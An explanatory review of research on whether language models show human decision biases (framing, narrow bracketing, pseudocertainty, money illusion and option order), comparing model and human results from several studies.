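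The cards also favour the safe option. In the outbreak, for example, the gamble takes effect two weeks late and has unknown side effects if scaled up, according to the cards. A model that switches to the safe option after reading this may be responding reasonably to new facts while remaining just as sensitive to the wording. Seeing the outcomes described both as losses and as gains evidently does not make every model consistent. At the four-card limit, GPT-4o-mini opened the worst-case card in 95% of runs and the benefits card in 86%, so it had usually seen both descriptions, along with reasons to avoid the gamble. It still chose the safe option only 34% of the time under loss wording, compared with 100% under gain wording.

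The reserve fund is the only scenario about money. With cards, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Qwen3 and Gemini chose the safe option for the fund in at least 97% of runs under either wording. Llama 4 Maverick chose it in 99% of runs when the prompt described the outcomes as gains and 87% when it described them as losses. GPT-4o-mini chose it in 100% of runs when the prompt described it as preserving $200,000, but in only 21% when the prompt described the same outcome as losing $400,000.

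The students' results are harder to interpret because the students decided for themselves how many cards to open. When they opened at most one card, they chose the safe option in 69% of decisions with gain wording and 49% with loss wording, a gap of 19 points before rounding. When they opened all four, the gap was 6 points, with an interval from −6 to 17. They opened all four less often in the loss scenarios (34% of decisions) than in the gain scenarios (54%), and the subjects and their order also differed between the frames. The data therefore can't show that reading more reduces framing effects in people, or that the models are more susceptible than the students.

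Gemini 2.5 Flash can reason before it answers, but Chandramouli and Gernand turned reasoning off so that all six models would answer directly. Its gap might differ with reasoning on.

### The 1979 gift problem and other biases

The pair of questions about a gift followed by a gain or a loss is less ambiguous. Bini and colleagues asked it of twelve models released between 2022 and 2024, as one of sixteen questions from psychology. They collected 100 responses to each question from each model, at a temperature of 0.5.

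On the gift problem, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro took the sure option in the gain frame and the gamble in the loss frame in all 100 responses. Their framing gap of 100 percentage points was twice that of Kahneman and Tversky's subjects. Llama 3 70B always took the sure option in both frames, but that could reflect a preference for the option labeled B.

A more serious concern is that the model may remember the original problem from its training data, since the prompt uses the same amounts, with dollars in place of Israeli pounds. The model gave the same answer to this prompt a hundred times, but it might answer differently if the amounts were unfamiliar.

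Only some of the other questions describe the same choice in different ways. Bini and colleagues divide the sixteen questions into ten about beliefs, such as estimating probabilities, and six about preferences. The table shows how often the largest model in each family gave the typical human answer to the preference questions.

| Preference question | Do both versions have the same outcomes? | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 70B |
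|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A gift, then a gain or a loss | Yes | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| A five-minute drive to save $5 on a calculator | Nearly | 81% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| A coin toss to win $110 or lose $100 | There is only one version | 0% | 66% | 88% | 0% |
| A 0.1% chance of $5,000 or a sure $5, first as gains and then as losses | No | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Bets on urns with known and unknown mixtures of colours | No | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
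| $100 on one day or $110 the next, starting now or in 30 days | No | 0% | 100% | 100% | 93% |

In the calculator question, a shopper is buying a jacket and a calculator for $140 together. The calculator costs $15 in one version and $125 in the other, and the jacket makes up the difference. Driving to another store saves $5 either way, but people are more willing to do it for the $15 calculator. The versions are only nearly equivalent because a $125 calculator is probably better, although the shopper gets it with or without the drive. The remaining questions instead test attitudes to losses, small probabilities, unknown odds and waiting. The lottery with a 0.1% chance is an example of reflection, not framing.

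This matters for the study's best-known finding, that more advanced models give more human-like answers on preference questions. The large newer models gave human-like answers 27 percentage points more often than their predecessors, and rational answers 23 points less often. They also gave rational answers 33 points less often than smaller models of the same generation, but the increase in human-like answers was not statistically significant. On the belief questions, newer and larger models were more rational.

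The preference averages combine one strictly equivalent pair with five other questions, so they don't establish that larger models are more sensitive to framing. The comparison by size is also rough, because developers often keep model sizes secret. Bini and colleagues had no size figure for GPT-4o, which they treat as the smaller version of GPT-4.

In the same study, telling the model to think of itself as a rational investor who uses expected utility raised the share of rational answers to the preference questions by 4.3 percentage points. Telling it to act as an ordinary retail investor lowered the share by 3.9 points.

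A longer prompt added a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility from final wealth, with a concave utility function. A model that followed this procedure on the gift problem would take the sure option in both frames. On the three questions related to prospect theory, however, the procedure did not improve on the one-sentence instruction. It lowered the share of rational answers by an estimated 10 points, which was not statistically significant. Adding a summary of prospect theory, with an instruction to avoid the mistakes it describes, lowered the share by 29 points.

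The answer template may be part of the reason. It puts the choice before an explanation of fewer than 50 words, so a conversational model that follows it chooses an option before writing any of the steps. The averages also include the coin toss and the reflected lottery, so they can't show how much any of these prompts reduced the framing gap on the gift problem.

### Does the subject of the story matter?

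In *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, Payne (2025) argues that the subject of a story determines how a model responds to gains and losses. He tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, OpenAI's reasoning model o3, and Claude Sonnet 4 (with and without extended thinking). Each model made 25 decisions in each frame of seven stories, including one in French.

Every story offers three options with the same expected value. The first gives 0.5 points for certain, the second has a 50% chance of 1 point, and the third has a 25% chance of 2 points. Payne scored these options 0, 1 and 2 for risk, and subtracted the average score in the gain version from the average in the loss version. A positive difference means the model took more risk in the loss version, as people usually do.

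| Story | What the loss version says | Difference in risk score across the five models |
|---|---|---|
| Championship game | The team is 15 points behind with two minutes left; in the gain version the score is level | +1.40 to +1.84 |
| Border dispute | A rival has occupied land that rightfully belongs to the country | +0.24 to +0.64 |
| Naval crisis | A rival controls waters that belong to the country | +0.23 to +0.44 |
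| Company merger | The company is losing customers to competitors | −0.24 to +0.12 |
| Trade route | The country is losing access to vital routes | −0.36 to +0.08 |
| Change of career | The industry is in decline, with widespread layoffs | −0.60 to −0.37 |

Payne concludes that the language of sport and war makes models take risks when losing, whereas the language of business and careers makes them cautious. But the two versions of each story describe different situations. A coach who is 15 points behind with two minutes left has little to gain from a cautious plan, which is the reason GPT-4o gave for choosing the all-out attack, while a coach whose team is level already has a good chance of winning. Similarly, a guaranteed job is worth more to someone whose industry is laying people off. A sensible adviser who considered these facts would probably change their advice in the same direction,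 so the changes in these two stories do not establish a violation of description invariance.

Payne's French story is a translation of the border dispute, so it is a better test of language alone. In all five models, the difference between the loss and gain versions was smaller in French than in English, and for Gemini it was negative. With only 25 answers per frame, the size of this change is uncertain for any one model.

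Payne also gave GPT-4o and o3 a version in mathematical notation, without a story. When they could say that the options were equally good, o3 did so in all 200 answers and GPT-4o in 196. When they had to choose, both took the certain option in every valid answer, in both the gain and loss versions. Payne infers that the framing effect comes from the language of the stories. However, the notation also removes the scoreboard, the layoffs and the occupied territory, so the models could no longer respond to those facts. In the solutions Payne quotes, o3 assumes that the value of an outcome is proportional to its size, which makes the three options equally good.

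Chandramouli and Gernand's mirrored scenarios are better evidence that subject matters, because most of them keep the facts the same in both wordings. GPT-4.1's remaining sensitivity to framing was almost entirely in the outbreak scenario, while GPT-4o-mini responded most strongly in the reserve fund scenario. The same subject can therefore produce a large framing gap in one model and none in another, which is hard to reconcile with a general rule about which subjects make models take risks.

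### How the answer format affects the result

A model's choice can stay the same while its probabilities change. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev, a model that returns a probability for each option and selects the most probable one. The study collected 2,000 responses to the disease problem and an edited version of it, each presented in both frames and both option orders.

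On the original problem, Jev chose the sure option in 100% of responses under gain wording and 97% under loss wording, a gap of 3 points. But loss wording raised the probability it gave to the gamble by an average of 34 points. Jev's confidence score for two options is 2p − 1, where p is the higher probability. This score fell from about 90% under gain wording to between 16% and 25% under loss wording, so the probability of the sure option fell from about 95% to about 60%. Jev still chose the sure option almost every time because it was still usually the more probable one. Software that drew its choice at random from the same probabilities would have shown a gap of 34 points.

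On the edited problem, Jev chose the sure option in all 1,000 responses. Loss wording lowered the probability Jev assigned to the gamble by about 11 points on average, the opposite of the human pattern. The wording affected the probabilities on both problems, but not in a consistent direction.

Temperature makes a similar difference when a model samples its answers, which complicates comparing the gaps of 27 to 79 points in the card experiment with the 100-point gaps on the gift problem. Chandramouli and Gernand ran the card experiment at a temperature of 1, while Bini and colleagues used 0.5 for the gift problem. If Llama 4 Maverick's scores were the same in every scenario, then by the formula in the first section, its shares of 84% and 5% at a temperature of 1 would become about 96% and 0.3% at 0.5. The gap would widen from 79 to 96 points with no change in how strongly the wording affected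 the scores.

GPT-4o's gap may depend on the answer format. The gap was 41 points when the model had to reply with one letter and had no cards, but zero on Payne's mathematical problems, where it wrote out a calculation. The two tests also used different language to describe the problem, so either difference could explain the result. Room for working did not eliminate the gap in the stories, where GPT-4o could also explain its decision but rarely calculated expected values.

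### Reasoning models and the current frontier

The evidence on reasoning models is mixed. In Payne's stories, o3 and the thinking version of Claude changed their choices about as much as the conversational models did. This doesn't show that they are sensitive to equivalent wordings, because the stories may have described different situations and the models may have reasoned correctly about each. Calculating expected values doesn't always settle the choice. o3 calculated them in about 85% of its answers to the military stories, found that the options were tied, and then decided on other grounds, such as deterrence or the danger of escalation.

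*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) compared reasoning and conversational models more directly. It tested seven models from four families, including GPT-5.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, on 30 management problems about six biases. Five of the problems concerned framing. The models answered on a 7- or 11-point scale, so the results measure how far answers moved along the scale, not how often a model switched between a sure option and a gamble.

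On the framing problems, all seven models shifted in the opposite direction from people. Across all six biases, reasoning models were no more consistent than conversational ones. The reasoning models' average shift was 0.03 larger on a scale from 0 to 1 (interval −0.01 to 0.07). GPT-5.1 wrote only about 117 tokens of reasoning per answer, whatever limit Kraishan requested, so the experiment did not test how it behaves after longer reasoning. Kraishan reports that Knipper and colleagues found DeepSeek-R1 and another reasoning model more resistant to framing than other models, with no comparable advantage on other biases.

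None of these studies tested a leading reasoning model of late 2026 on a choice between a sure option and a gamble in which the gain and loss wordings were strictly equivalent. The card experiment is from November 2026, but its three OpenAI models date from 2024 and early 2025, and all six models answered without reasoning first. Ge and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 on choices between lotteries, but their loss versions were reflected problems, which change the outcomes as well as the wording.

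Some indirect evidence suggests that reasoning models would choose consistently when the payoffs are plain sums of money. Those that Ge and colleagues tested chose much like expected-value maximisers. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) similarly found that models in many cases seemed to treat the amount of a good as its value, although the study examined only some alternative framings. The options in the gift problem have equal expected values, so a model that breaks ties in favour of certainty, as o3 did in the mathematical version of Payne's problems, will take the sure option in both frames. When the problem is presented as a story, the model may use details of the story to break the tie instead, and o3's answers to the military stories suggest that this can lead it to a different option even after a correct calculation.

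## Do models notice that separate choices add up?

In the gift problem, a chooser has to add one fixed sum to every option. Many decisions require more addition, because several choices made at about the same time affect the same bank balance. In the article that introduced the disease problem, Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 people two choices on one page and asked them to read both before answering.

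The first choice was between A, a sure gain of $240, and B, a 25% chance of gaining $1,000. The second was between C, a sure loss of $750, and D, a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most people chose A (84%) and D (87%), and 73% chose both. Only 3% chose B and C. The table shows the combined outcomes of each pair, assuming B and D are separate draws.

| Pair | Combined result | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
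| A and C | Lose $510 for certain | −$510 |
| A and D | 25% chance of gaining $240, 75% chance of losing $760 | −$510 |
| B and C | 25% chance of gaining $250, 75% chance of losing $750 | −$500 |
| B and D | 6.25% chance of gaining $1,000, 37.5% chance of breaking even, 56.25% chance of losing $1,000 | −$500 |

B with C has the same probabilities as A with D, but each outcome is $10 better, so A with D is a dominated option. When Tversky and Kahneman showed these two combined options to another 86 people, all of them chose B with C.

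Prospect theory explains the popular answers if people value each choice separately. Using square roots to illustrate again, the sure $240 has a value of 15.5 and the chance of $1,000 has a value of 7.9, so people would prefer A. The sure loss has a value of −27.4 and the risky one −23.7, so they would prefer D. The share who chose both, 73%, is also what we would expect if the two answers were independent, since 84% of 87% is 73%.

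The mistake is less common when the stakes are small and real, but it doesn't disappear. Tversky and Kahneman divided the sums by 50 and let one participant in ten play for money, and 60% of the 126 people still chose A and D. Rabin and Weizsäcker tested the problem in a London laboratory, using pounds, and in a survey of the US population (*Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, 2009).

| Version | People | Chose A and D |
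|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, two choices, real stakes of up to £10 | 53 | 28% |
| Laboratory, two choices, same sums but hypothetical | 44 | 34% |
| Laboratory, two choices, hypothetical sums 100 times larger | 48 | 54% |
| Laboratory, four combined options, real stakes of up to £10 | 45 | 0% |
| US survey, two choices, hypothetical | 88 | 66% |
| US survey, four combined options, hypothetical | 86 | 6% |

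The two separate choices allow four pairs of options, so the versions with four combined options are exactly equivalent to them. Tversky and Kahneman's 86 participants saw only two of the four combinations.

### Narrow bracketing

*Narrow bracketing* means making each of several choices on its own, although only their combined result matters. *Broad bracketing* means choosing among the combined results. In *Narrow Bracketing in Work Choices*, Fallucchi and Kaufmann (2021) predict that a broad bracketer will reach the same total whenever the possible totals are the same, however the experimenter divides them between the choices. They predict that a narrow bracketer will pick the same option in the first choice whatever options the second choice offers.

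The two methods always agree for an agent that maximises expected value, because the expected value of two lotteries together is the sum of their expected values. Such an agent loses nothing by making its decisions one at a time. In the problem above, it picks B, which is worth $250 on average, and is indifferent between C and D.

The methods also agree for a chooser who steadily dislikes risk, with the utility function −exp(−x/k) for some positive k, provided that the gambles are independent. If X and Y are the results of the two choices, then

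E[−exp(−(X + Y)/k)] = −E[exp(−X/k)] × E[exp(−Y/k)].

The second choice only multiplies the score of every option in the first by the same positive number, which can't change their order.

Almost everyone else can end up choosing a dominated combination. Rabin and Weizsäcker prove that if a narrow bracketer's aversion to some gamble changes when the same sum is added to all its outcomes, that person will choose a dominated combination in some pair of independent choices. The proof doesn't assume prospect theory or a switch from avoiding risk to seeking it. They also prove that people who give weight to both the total and each choice alone will make the same mistake in some pair, even if the weight on the separate choices is small.

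Independence matters because related gambles can cancel out. Suppose one bet wins $110 on heads and loses $100 on tails, and another bet on the same toss wins $110 on tails and loses $100 on heads. A cautious person might refuse each bet, but together they pay $10 for certain. *A Theory of Choice Bracketing Under Risk* (Zhang, 2021) separates two reasons someone might miss this. A narrow bracketer may know that the bets are linked but still judge them one at a time. Someone with *correlation neglect* adds up the results but treats the bets as unrelated. Tversky and Kahneman's problem isolates the first mistake, because A with D is dominated even though the gambles are unrelated.

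People can fail to add up separate choices even when the arithmetic is easy, so the effort of adding doesn't seem to fully explain the failure. Fallucchi and Kaufmann asked online workers how much extra pay they would need to decode 30 sequences of letters instead of 15. In one scenario, the average answer was $2.88 when the offer gave the total work. It was only $2.07 when the offer described the same work as 15 required sequences plus either none or 15 more, although workers only had to add 15 and 15 to find the total.

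Estimates of how common narrow bracketing is depend on the test. Rabin and Weizsäcker estimated that 89% of their survey respondents bracketed narrowly, using a model that assumes everyone has the same attitude to risk. *Revealing choice bracketing* (Ellis and Freeman, 2024) allowed preferences to differ and checked whether each person's choices were consistent with narrow or broad bracketing in three experiments, on investing, sharing money and shopping. Between 40% and 43% of people were consistent with narrow bracketing and at most 16% with broad bracketing. The rest fitted neither exactly, though narrow bracketing best described 74% of people overall.

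### How a counterparty can profit

Suppose a client holds a ticket with a 25% chance of paying $1,000 and owes a dealer $1,000. The dealer offers to buy the ticket for $240. Separately, the dealer lets the client choose between paying $750 to settle the debt and entering a draw with a 25% chance that the debt is cancelled and a 75% chance that all of it falls due. These are Tversky and Kahneman's two choices in a different story.

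A client who answers as most people did sells the ticket (A) and takes the draw (D). The dealer can then use the ticket itself as the draw. If it wins, the dealer collects $1,000 on the ticket and cancels the debt. If it loses, the dealer collects the $1,000 debt. After the $240 paid for the ticket, the dealer keeps $760 either way, without risk. If the client had kept the ticket and settled, the dealer would have received $750. The client is $10 worse off whether or not the ticket wins.

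In effect, the client sells a 25% chance of $1,000 for $240 and buys it back for $250. The $250 is the discount the client gives up by refusing to settle. The dealer can adjust both prices to the client's attitudes. A client with the square-root values above would sell the chance for $63 and pay $437 to get it back, so the dealer would make $374. Rabin and Weizsäcker estimate from their survey that a typical respondent could lose about $183 in a single pair of choices, with outcomes between a loss of $1,550 and a gain of $2,500. They did not study how often such pairs arise outside the laboratory.

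The profit depends on presenting the offers separately, since a client who sees the totals will reject the worse one. Adding up only some of the amounts also helps the client. Ke and Zhang (2026) show in *Decision Making Under Multidimensional Risk* that grouping income sources into fewer, larger brackets makes dominated choices easier to avoid.

### Lotteries in stages and prices in parts

In a two-stage lottery, the chooser has to multiply probabilities instead of adding sums. Tversky and Kahneman repeated their 1979 two-stage question with the same probabilities, prizes of $30 and $45, and a one-in-ten chance of playing for money. Of the 85 people who read the two-stage version, 74% chose the $30 option, compared with 42% of the 81 who read the multiplied-out version (a 25% chance of $30 or a 20% chance of $45). The $45 option has the higher expected value in both versions, at $9 against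 $7.50.

Tversky and Kahneman call this the *pseudocertainty effect*, because the $30 seems certain although the player has only a one-in-four chance of reaching it. They report a similar result for a vaccine that cuts the risk of a disease from 20% to 10%. People liked the vaccine better when it was described as giving full protection against one of two equally likely virus strains than when it was described as working in half of cases.

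A price can also come in parts. A hotel room at $100 costs the same as a room at $80 with a $20 cleaning fee, and the two descriptions are equivalent if the buyer sees the fee before deciding. Many real fees appear later. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a benchmark of how well online shops serve AI purchasing agents, cites field experiments in which revealing fees late led people to buy more items and more expensive ones. These experiments change what buyers know when they first choose, so they don't isolate the effect of splitting the price.

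Since May 2025, a US federal rule has required sellers of short-term lodging and live-event tickets to show a total price, though the total may leave out shipping and government charges. *Get In, Decide, Prove* points out that an agent with a fixed budget can stop when it can't work out the most it might have to pay. Stopping protects the budget, but the agent could still favour an $80 room with a $25 fee over a $100 room with no fee.

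### What researchers have asked models

No published experiment appears to give a language model Tversky and Kahneman's two concurrent choices, a two-stage lottery and its one-stage equivalent, or one price both whole and in parts. The closest of several similar tests is the gift problem, which Ellis and Freeman treat as a special case of bracketing where one of the "choices" has a single option, the gift. On that reading, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro bracketed narrowly in 2024, since their answers reversed completely when part of the payoff was moved into the gift. However, the models may have been repeating the published human answers, and adding a fixed sum is easier than combining two open decisions.

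A prompt that lists several gambles doesn't test bracketing if it tells the model to treat each one separately, because a model that follows this instruction brackets narrowly at the researcher's request. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) lists many 50/50 gambles together but tells the model to treat each as a separate, independent choice. Bini and colleagues do the same with the two versions of the jacket and calculator question, which they label "narrow framing".

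*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tests models on four standard axioms: completeness (being able to compare any two lotteries), transitivity, continuity and independence. All four concern lotteries whose probabilities are already multiplied out, so a model could satisfy every one of them and still choose differently when the same lottery is described in two stages. For prices, *ComboShoppingBench* (2026) checks whether a shopping agent's report is complete and whether the discounted price plus the delivery fee equals the final payment. This tests whether the agent can add, but not whether it would buy something else if the shop quoted the total.

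Researchers have done more work on *mental accounting*, the habit of assigning money to separate accounts and judging each account by itself. In Tversky and Kahneman's example, a theatregoer arrives having lost either a $10 note or a $10 ticket. When the loss was the note, 88% of people said they would still buy a ticket, but only 46% said they would buy another when the loss was the ticket, although the money left and the play are the same in both cases.

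*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) adapts the theatre story to investing. In one version, the investment is lost and the model rates on a seven-point scale whether to make another like it. In the other, an unrelated loss of the same size occurs and the model rates whether to go ahead with the original plan. Unlike a lost ticket, which isn't evidence about the play, a lost investment may be a sign that the next one is risky too. The two versions therefore differ in more than the account the loss belongs to, and a model could sensibly rate them differently.

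Leng (2024), in *Can LLMs Mimic Human-Like Mental Accounting and Behavioral Biases?*, asked models about such situations in English, Chinese, Spanish and French. People often prefer to count gains one by one and lump losses together, which makes gains feel larger and losses smaller. The models did not follow this pattern. When events were spread over time, they tended to keep both gains and losses separate in every language except English. If language changes how a model groups the same events, translating a problem may also change the model's choices, though Leng's questions were not matched pairs of equivalent gambles.

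Investors who keep a mental account for each share tend to sell those that have risen (winners) and hold on to those that have fallen (losers). The usual measure of this tendency divides the rate of selling winners by the rate of selling losers, so an investor who ignores the purchase price should score about 1. In *Calibrating Behavioral Parameters with Large Language Models*, Yee and Sharma report ratios of 0.01 to 0.21 for GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 1.6 for people, and conclude that the models are less biased. On the usual definition, however, the models sold losers far more readily than winners, which is the reverse of the human tendency but still depends on the purchase price.

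Mental accounts can also close. *Representation Without Control* (2026) tests language models for the *realization effect*, which the economist Alex Imas described in people. Gamblers who are behind take more risk while the loss exists only on paper, and less once the money has left their account. They have lost the same amount in both cases, but once the money is gone, the next bet no longer belongs to the same bracket as the loss.

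### The missing test

A direct test of bracketing needs three versions of the same two choices. The separate version puts each choice in its own conversation, with no mention of the other. The joint version puts both in one prompt, with a statement that both count, that the results will be added and that the draws are independent. The combined version lists the four possible pairs as single options, with their outcomes already added. The dollar amounts should be new, in case the model remembers the original ones. For example, the first choice could be between A, a sure gain of $570, and B, a 30% chance of gaining $2,000. The second could be between C, a sure loss of $1,400, and D, a 70% chance of losing $2,000. B with C is then $30 better than A with D.

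| Chooser | Separate | Joint | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brackets narrowly, avoids risk in gains and seeks it in losses | A; D | A and D | Any other pair |
| Has the same attitudes but adds up when it sees both choices | A; D | Same pair as in the combined version | Any pair except A and D |
| Goes by expected value | B; C or D | B with C or D | B with C or D |
| Steadily dislikes risk | A; C | A and C | A and C |

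A model that brackets narrowly will often choose A and D in the joint version but rarely in the combined one. Choosing A and D in the separate version is not a mistake, because neither conversation contains the information needed to avoid that pair. The combined version is a necessary control because 29% of people in another of Rabin and Weizsäcker's problems picked the dominated pair even after seeing the totals. The researchers could not explain why.

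Random answers complicate the comparison. A model that chooses A 60% of the time and D 60% of the time, independently, will choose both 36% of the time. Researchers should therefore also change the second choice and check whether the model still chooses A equally often. Under narrow bracketing it should, even if its answers vary from one run to the next. *Entangled vs. Separable Choice* (2024) develops a formal test for choosers whose answers are random, without assuming that they maximise anything.

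Another equivalent version subtracts $500 from every outcome in Tversky and Kahneman's first choice and adds $500 to every outcome in the second. The totals for the four combinations of choices stay the same, but the first choice is now between a sure loss of $260 and a gamble with a 25% chance of gaining $500 and a 75% chance of losing $500. The second is between a sure loss of $250 and the same gamble. Even a narrow bracketer has no reason to accept a sure loss of $260 over this gamble and then refuse a sure loss of $250. If a model chooses A and D in the original version but not in this one, its choices depend on how the prompt divides the money.

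None of these versions can show how a model brackets if it maximises expected value, as many reasoning models seem to do with plain sums of money. For such models, the researcher can set a goal that depends on the total, much as Ellis and Freeman did by assigning values to bundles of fictitious goods. Suppose a model must finish with at least $100 and makes two choices, each between a sure $50 and a 40% chance of $100. A narrow bracketer considers each choice alone and sees that $50 falls short, so it gambles both times and has a 64% chance of reaching the target. A model that adds up the two choices takes $50 twice and always reaches it.

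## Does the layout of the same payoffs change the choice?

A prompt can quote a price as units per point or as points per unit, put the safe option first or second, and give a probability as a percentage or as a list of past results. These details have little bearing on what the options are worth, so a choice that depends on them is harder to defend than one that depends on whether the prompt says "saved" or "die".

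### Restating a price

In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5-Turbo, which then powered ChatGPT, divide 100 points between two goods at 25 sets of prices. They repeated this 100 times for each of four pairs of goods: two risky assets; a payment today and one in a month; a payment to the chooser and one to a stranger; and meat and tomatoes.

No single answer is wrong, since a chooser may simply like tomatoes, so the researchers checked whether all 25 answers could come from one set of preferences. Suppose a unit of A costs 1 point and a unit of B costs 2, and the chooser spends all 100 points on 20 of A and 40 of B. The prices then swap, and the chooser spends all 100 points on 40 of A and 20 of B. At the first prices, the second bundle would have cost only 40 + 2 × 20 = 80 points, so choosing the first bundle revealed a preference for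 it. At the second prices, the same reasoning shows a preference for the second bundle. A chooser who always wants more of both goods cannot hold both preferences.

The full test looks for such contradictions along chains of any length. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that choices pass it exactly when some well-behaved utility function could have produced them. To measure how badly a set of choices fails, economists relax the comparison. If xᵢ is the bundle bought at prices pᵢ, they count another bundle xⱼ as affordable only when

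pᵢ · xⱼ ≤ e (pᵢ · xᵢ),

and the score is the largest e, up to 1, at which no contradiction remains. In the example, each rejected bundle cost 80% of the budget, so the score is 0.8. This is the index that Wang and colleagues used to compare one long prompt with a running dialogue. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) notes a small exception: when a rejected bundle costs exactly as much as the chosen one, a contradiction can survive at a score of 1.

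The original prompt gave prices in the form "1 point = X units". A second version used "Y points = 1 unit" without changing the budgets, so "1 point = 0.5 units" became "2 points = 1 unit". In a third version, the model chose from a list of 11 options instead of dividing the points freely. The table gives average scores and, for comparison, those of people who saw the original format.

| Area | GPT, units per point | GPT, points per unit | GPT, 11 options | People, units per point |
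|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 | 0.980 |
| Time | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 | 0.985 |
| Sharing | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 | 0.967 |
| Food | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 | 0.963 |

GPT was more consistent than people in the original format, but it lost that advantage when the researchers inverted the way the price was stated. It also almost stopped responding to prices in the risk task, where the correlation between relative price and relative quantity went from −0.98 to −0.05. In the sharing task the correlation became positive (0.27), so GPT tended to give more to whichever person was more expensive to pay. People's consistency scores also fell under the new formats, but by less.

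Chen and colleagues suggest that GPT defaulted to splitting its points equally when the format was unfamiliar. That can't be the whole explanation, because a model that always spent 50 points on each good would score a perfect 1. Another possibility, which they did not test, is that GPT moved points towards the larger number. That strategy makes sense when the number is units per point, but it is backwards when the number is points per unit.

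The score can also miss changes in a model's choices. A model that always spends equal points under one wording and always buys equal quantities under the other would score 1 both times, even though its choices differ. So although a fall in the score is evidence that the wording changed the choices, a steady score isn't evidence that they stayed the same.

The version with 11 options is a weaker test of description invariance because it removes most of the possible divisions. A chooser whose favourite lies between two options has to take one of them, and can look slightly inconsistent as a result. When Wang and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2025 with 21 options, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 stayed at or near 1. On the risk task, Llama-3.1-8B dropped from 0.95 to 0.85 and Qwen2.5-7B from 0.98 to 0.90. They did not repeat the test with restated prices, so the cleaner of the two results still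 comes from a model released in 2023. The model's age matters because, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the findings of such tests vary with the prompt, the model, its version and the kind of decision.

### Real and nominal amounts

A sum can also be restated by adjusting it for inflation. *Money illusion* is the tendency to judge amounts by their face value rather than by what they buy. Shafir, Diamond and Tversky documented it in people in 1997. *Money Illusion in Large Language Models* (Ciganovic, Macchitella and Panaccione, 2025) put twelve of the original questions to six models: Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4.1, DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. Each model answered each question ten times, for 60 answers per question.

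One problem describes the same two contracts in three ways. A firm is selling computer systems, now priced at $1,000, for delivery in about two years, when prices will probably be about 20% higher. It can agree on a price of $1,200 now or accept the market price at delivery.

| Wording | What it says about the market-price contract | Models choosing it | People choosing it in 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|
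| Real | Real profit stays about the same whatever inflation turns out to be | 100% | 81% |
| Nominal | The firm gets more than $1,200 if inflation exceeds 20%, and less if it is lower | 60% | 59% |
| Neutral | Only the terms | 72% | 54% |

The gap between the real and nominal wordings is 40 points for the models and 22 for people. However, the real wording explains that costs and prices move together and states the conclusion about profit, while the other two leave the model to work this out. The fairer comparison is between the nominal and neutral wordings, and their 12-point difference is within the margin of error for 60 answers each. Those answers are also pooled from six models, so a 60% share could mean that each model gave mixed answers or that different models chose differently.

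Another question changes only the unit of money. All prices, salaries and benefits have risen by 25% in six months, and an armchair that cost $400 now costs $500. The models were as likely to buy it as before in 67% of answers and less likely in the other 33%, compared with 55% and 38% for people. Some recent models therefore still react to face value even when told that incomes have kept pace with prices. The models' memory of the 1997 study may have affected the results, since a few answers mentioned it by name.

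Most of the remaining questions are about other people. The models almost always picked the worker with a 2% raise and no inflation over the one with a 5% raise and 4% inflation as better off economically. Their answers about which worker was happier split about evenly. Ciganovic and colleagues see some money illusion in the answers about happiness, but those answers may only reflect a reasonable guess that the workers themselves have this illusion.

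### Position in the menu

The order in which options are listed should not affect the choice. Buchanan and Foster, in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested this on twelve models that answered with a single letter. Each prompt described two portfolios by their expected return and its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the return varies. Every pair appeared in both orders.

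The method treats the model's output scores as the utilities of a partly random chooser, who adds a random error to each score and picks the option with the highest total. If the errors follow a particular bell-like curve (the Gumbel distribution), this chooser's probabilities are exactly those that the sampling formula gives for a language model. The equivalence is a mathematical fact and holds for any scores whatever. Whether the scores behave like the values of the portfolios is a separate question, which Buchanan and Foster examined by fitting

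s(A) − s(B) = α + κ [(μ_A − μ_B) − β (R_A − R_B)].

μ is the expected return in percent, and R is the standard deviation squared plus μ squared. β measures risk aversion, κ measures how strongly a difference in utility affects the scores, and α is the advantage of being listed first. The researchers read the scores directly for seven open models and estimated the same quantities for five closed models, mainly from repeated answers.

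They also ran six checks on whether the scores could represent stable preferences. All twelve models passed two perfectly. They favoured a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk, and their preferences changed smoothly as the portfolios changed. A third check measured how much probability the models assigned to the letters in the menu, which was at least 96% for every model except Llama 3.1 8B (90%) and Llama 3.1 70B (76%). The table shows scores on the other three checks, each with a maximum of 1, and the estimated risk aversion.

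| Model | Same portfolio listed twice | Transitivity | Worse third portfolio added | Risk aversion β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.001 | 0.983 | 0.322 | 0.003 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.014 | 0.957 | 0.644 | 0.003 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.000 | 0.968 | 0.122 | 0.004 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.797 | 0.986 | 0.327 | 0.008 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.088 | 0.994 | 0.824 | 0.011 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.920 | 0.009 |
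| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.269 | 1.000 | 0.763 | 0.005 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.072 | 0.857 | 0.498 | 0.004 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.503 | 0.005 |
| GPT-4o | 0.009 | 1.000 | 0.301 | 0.007 |
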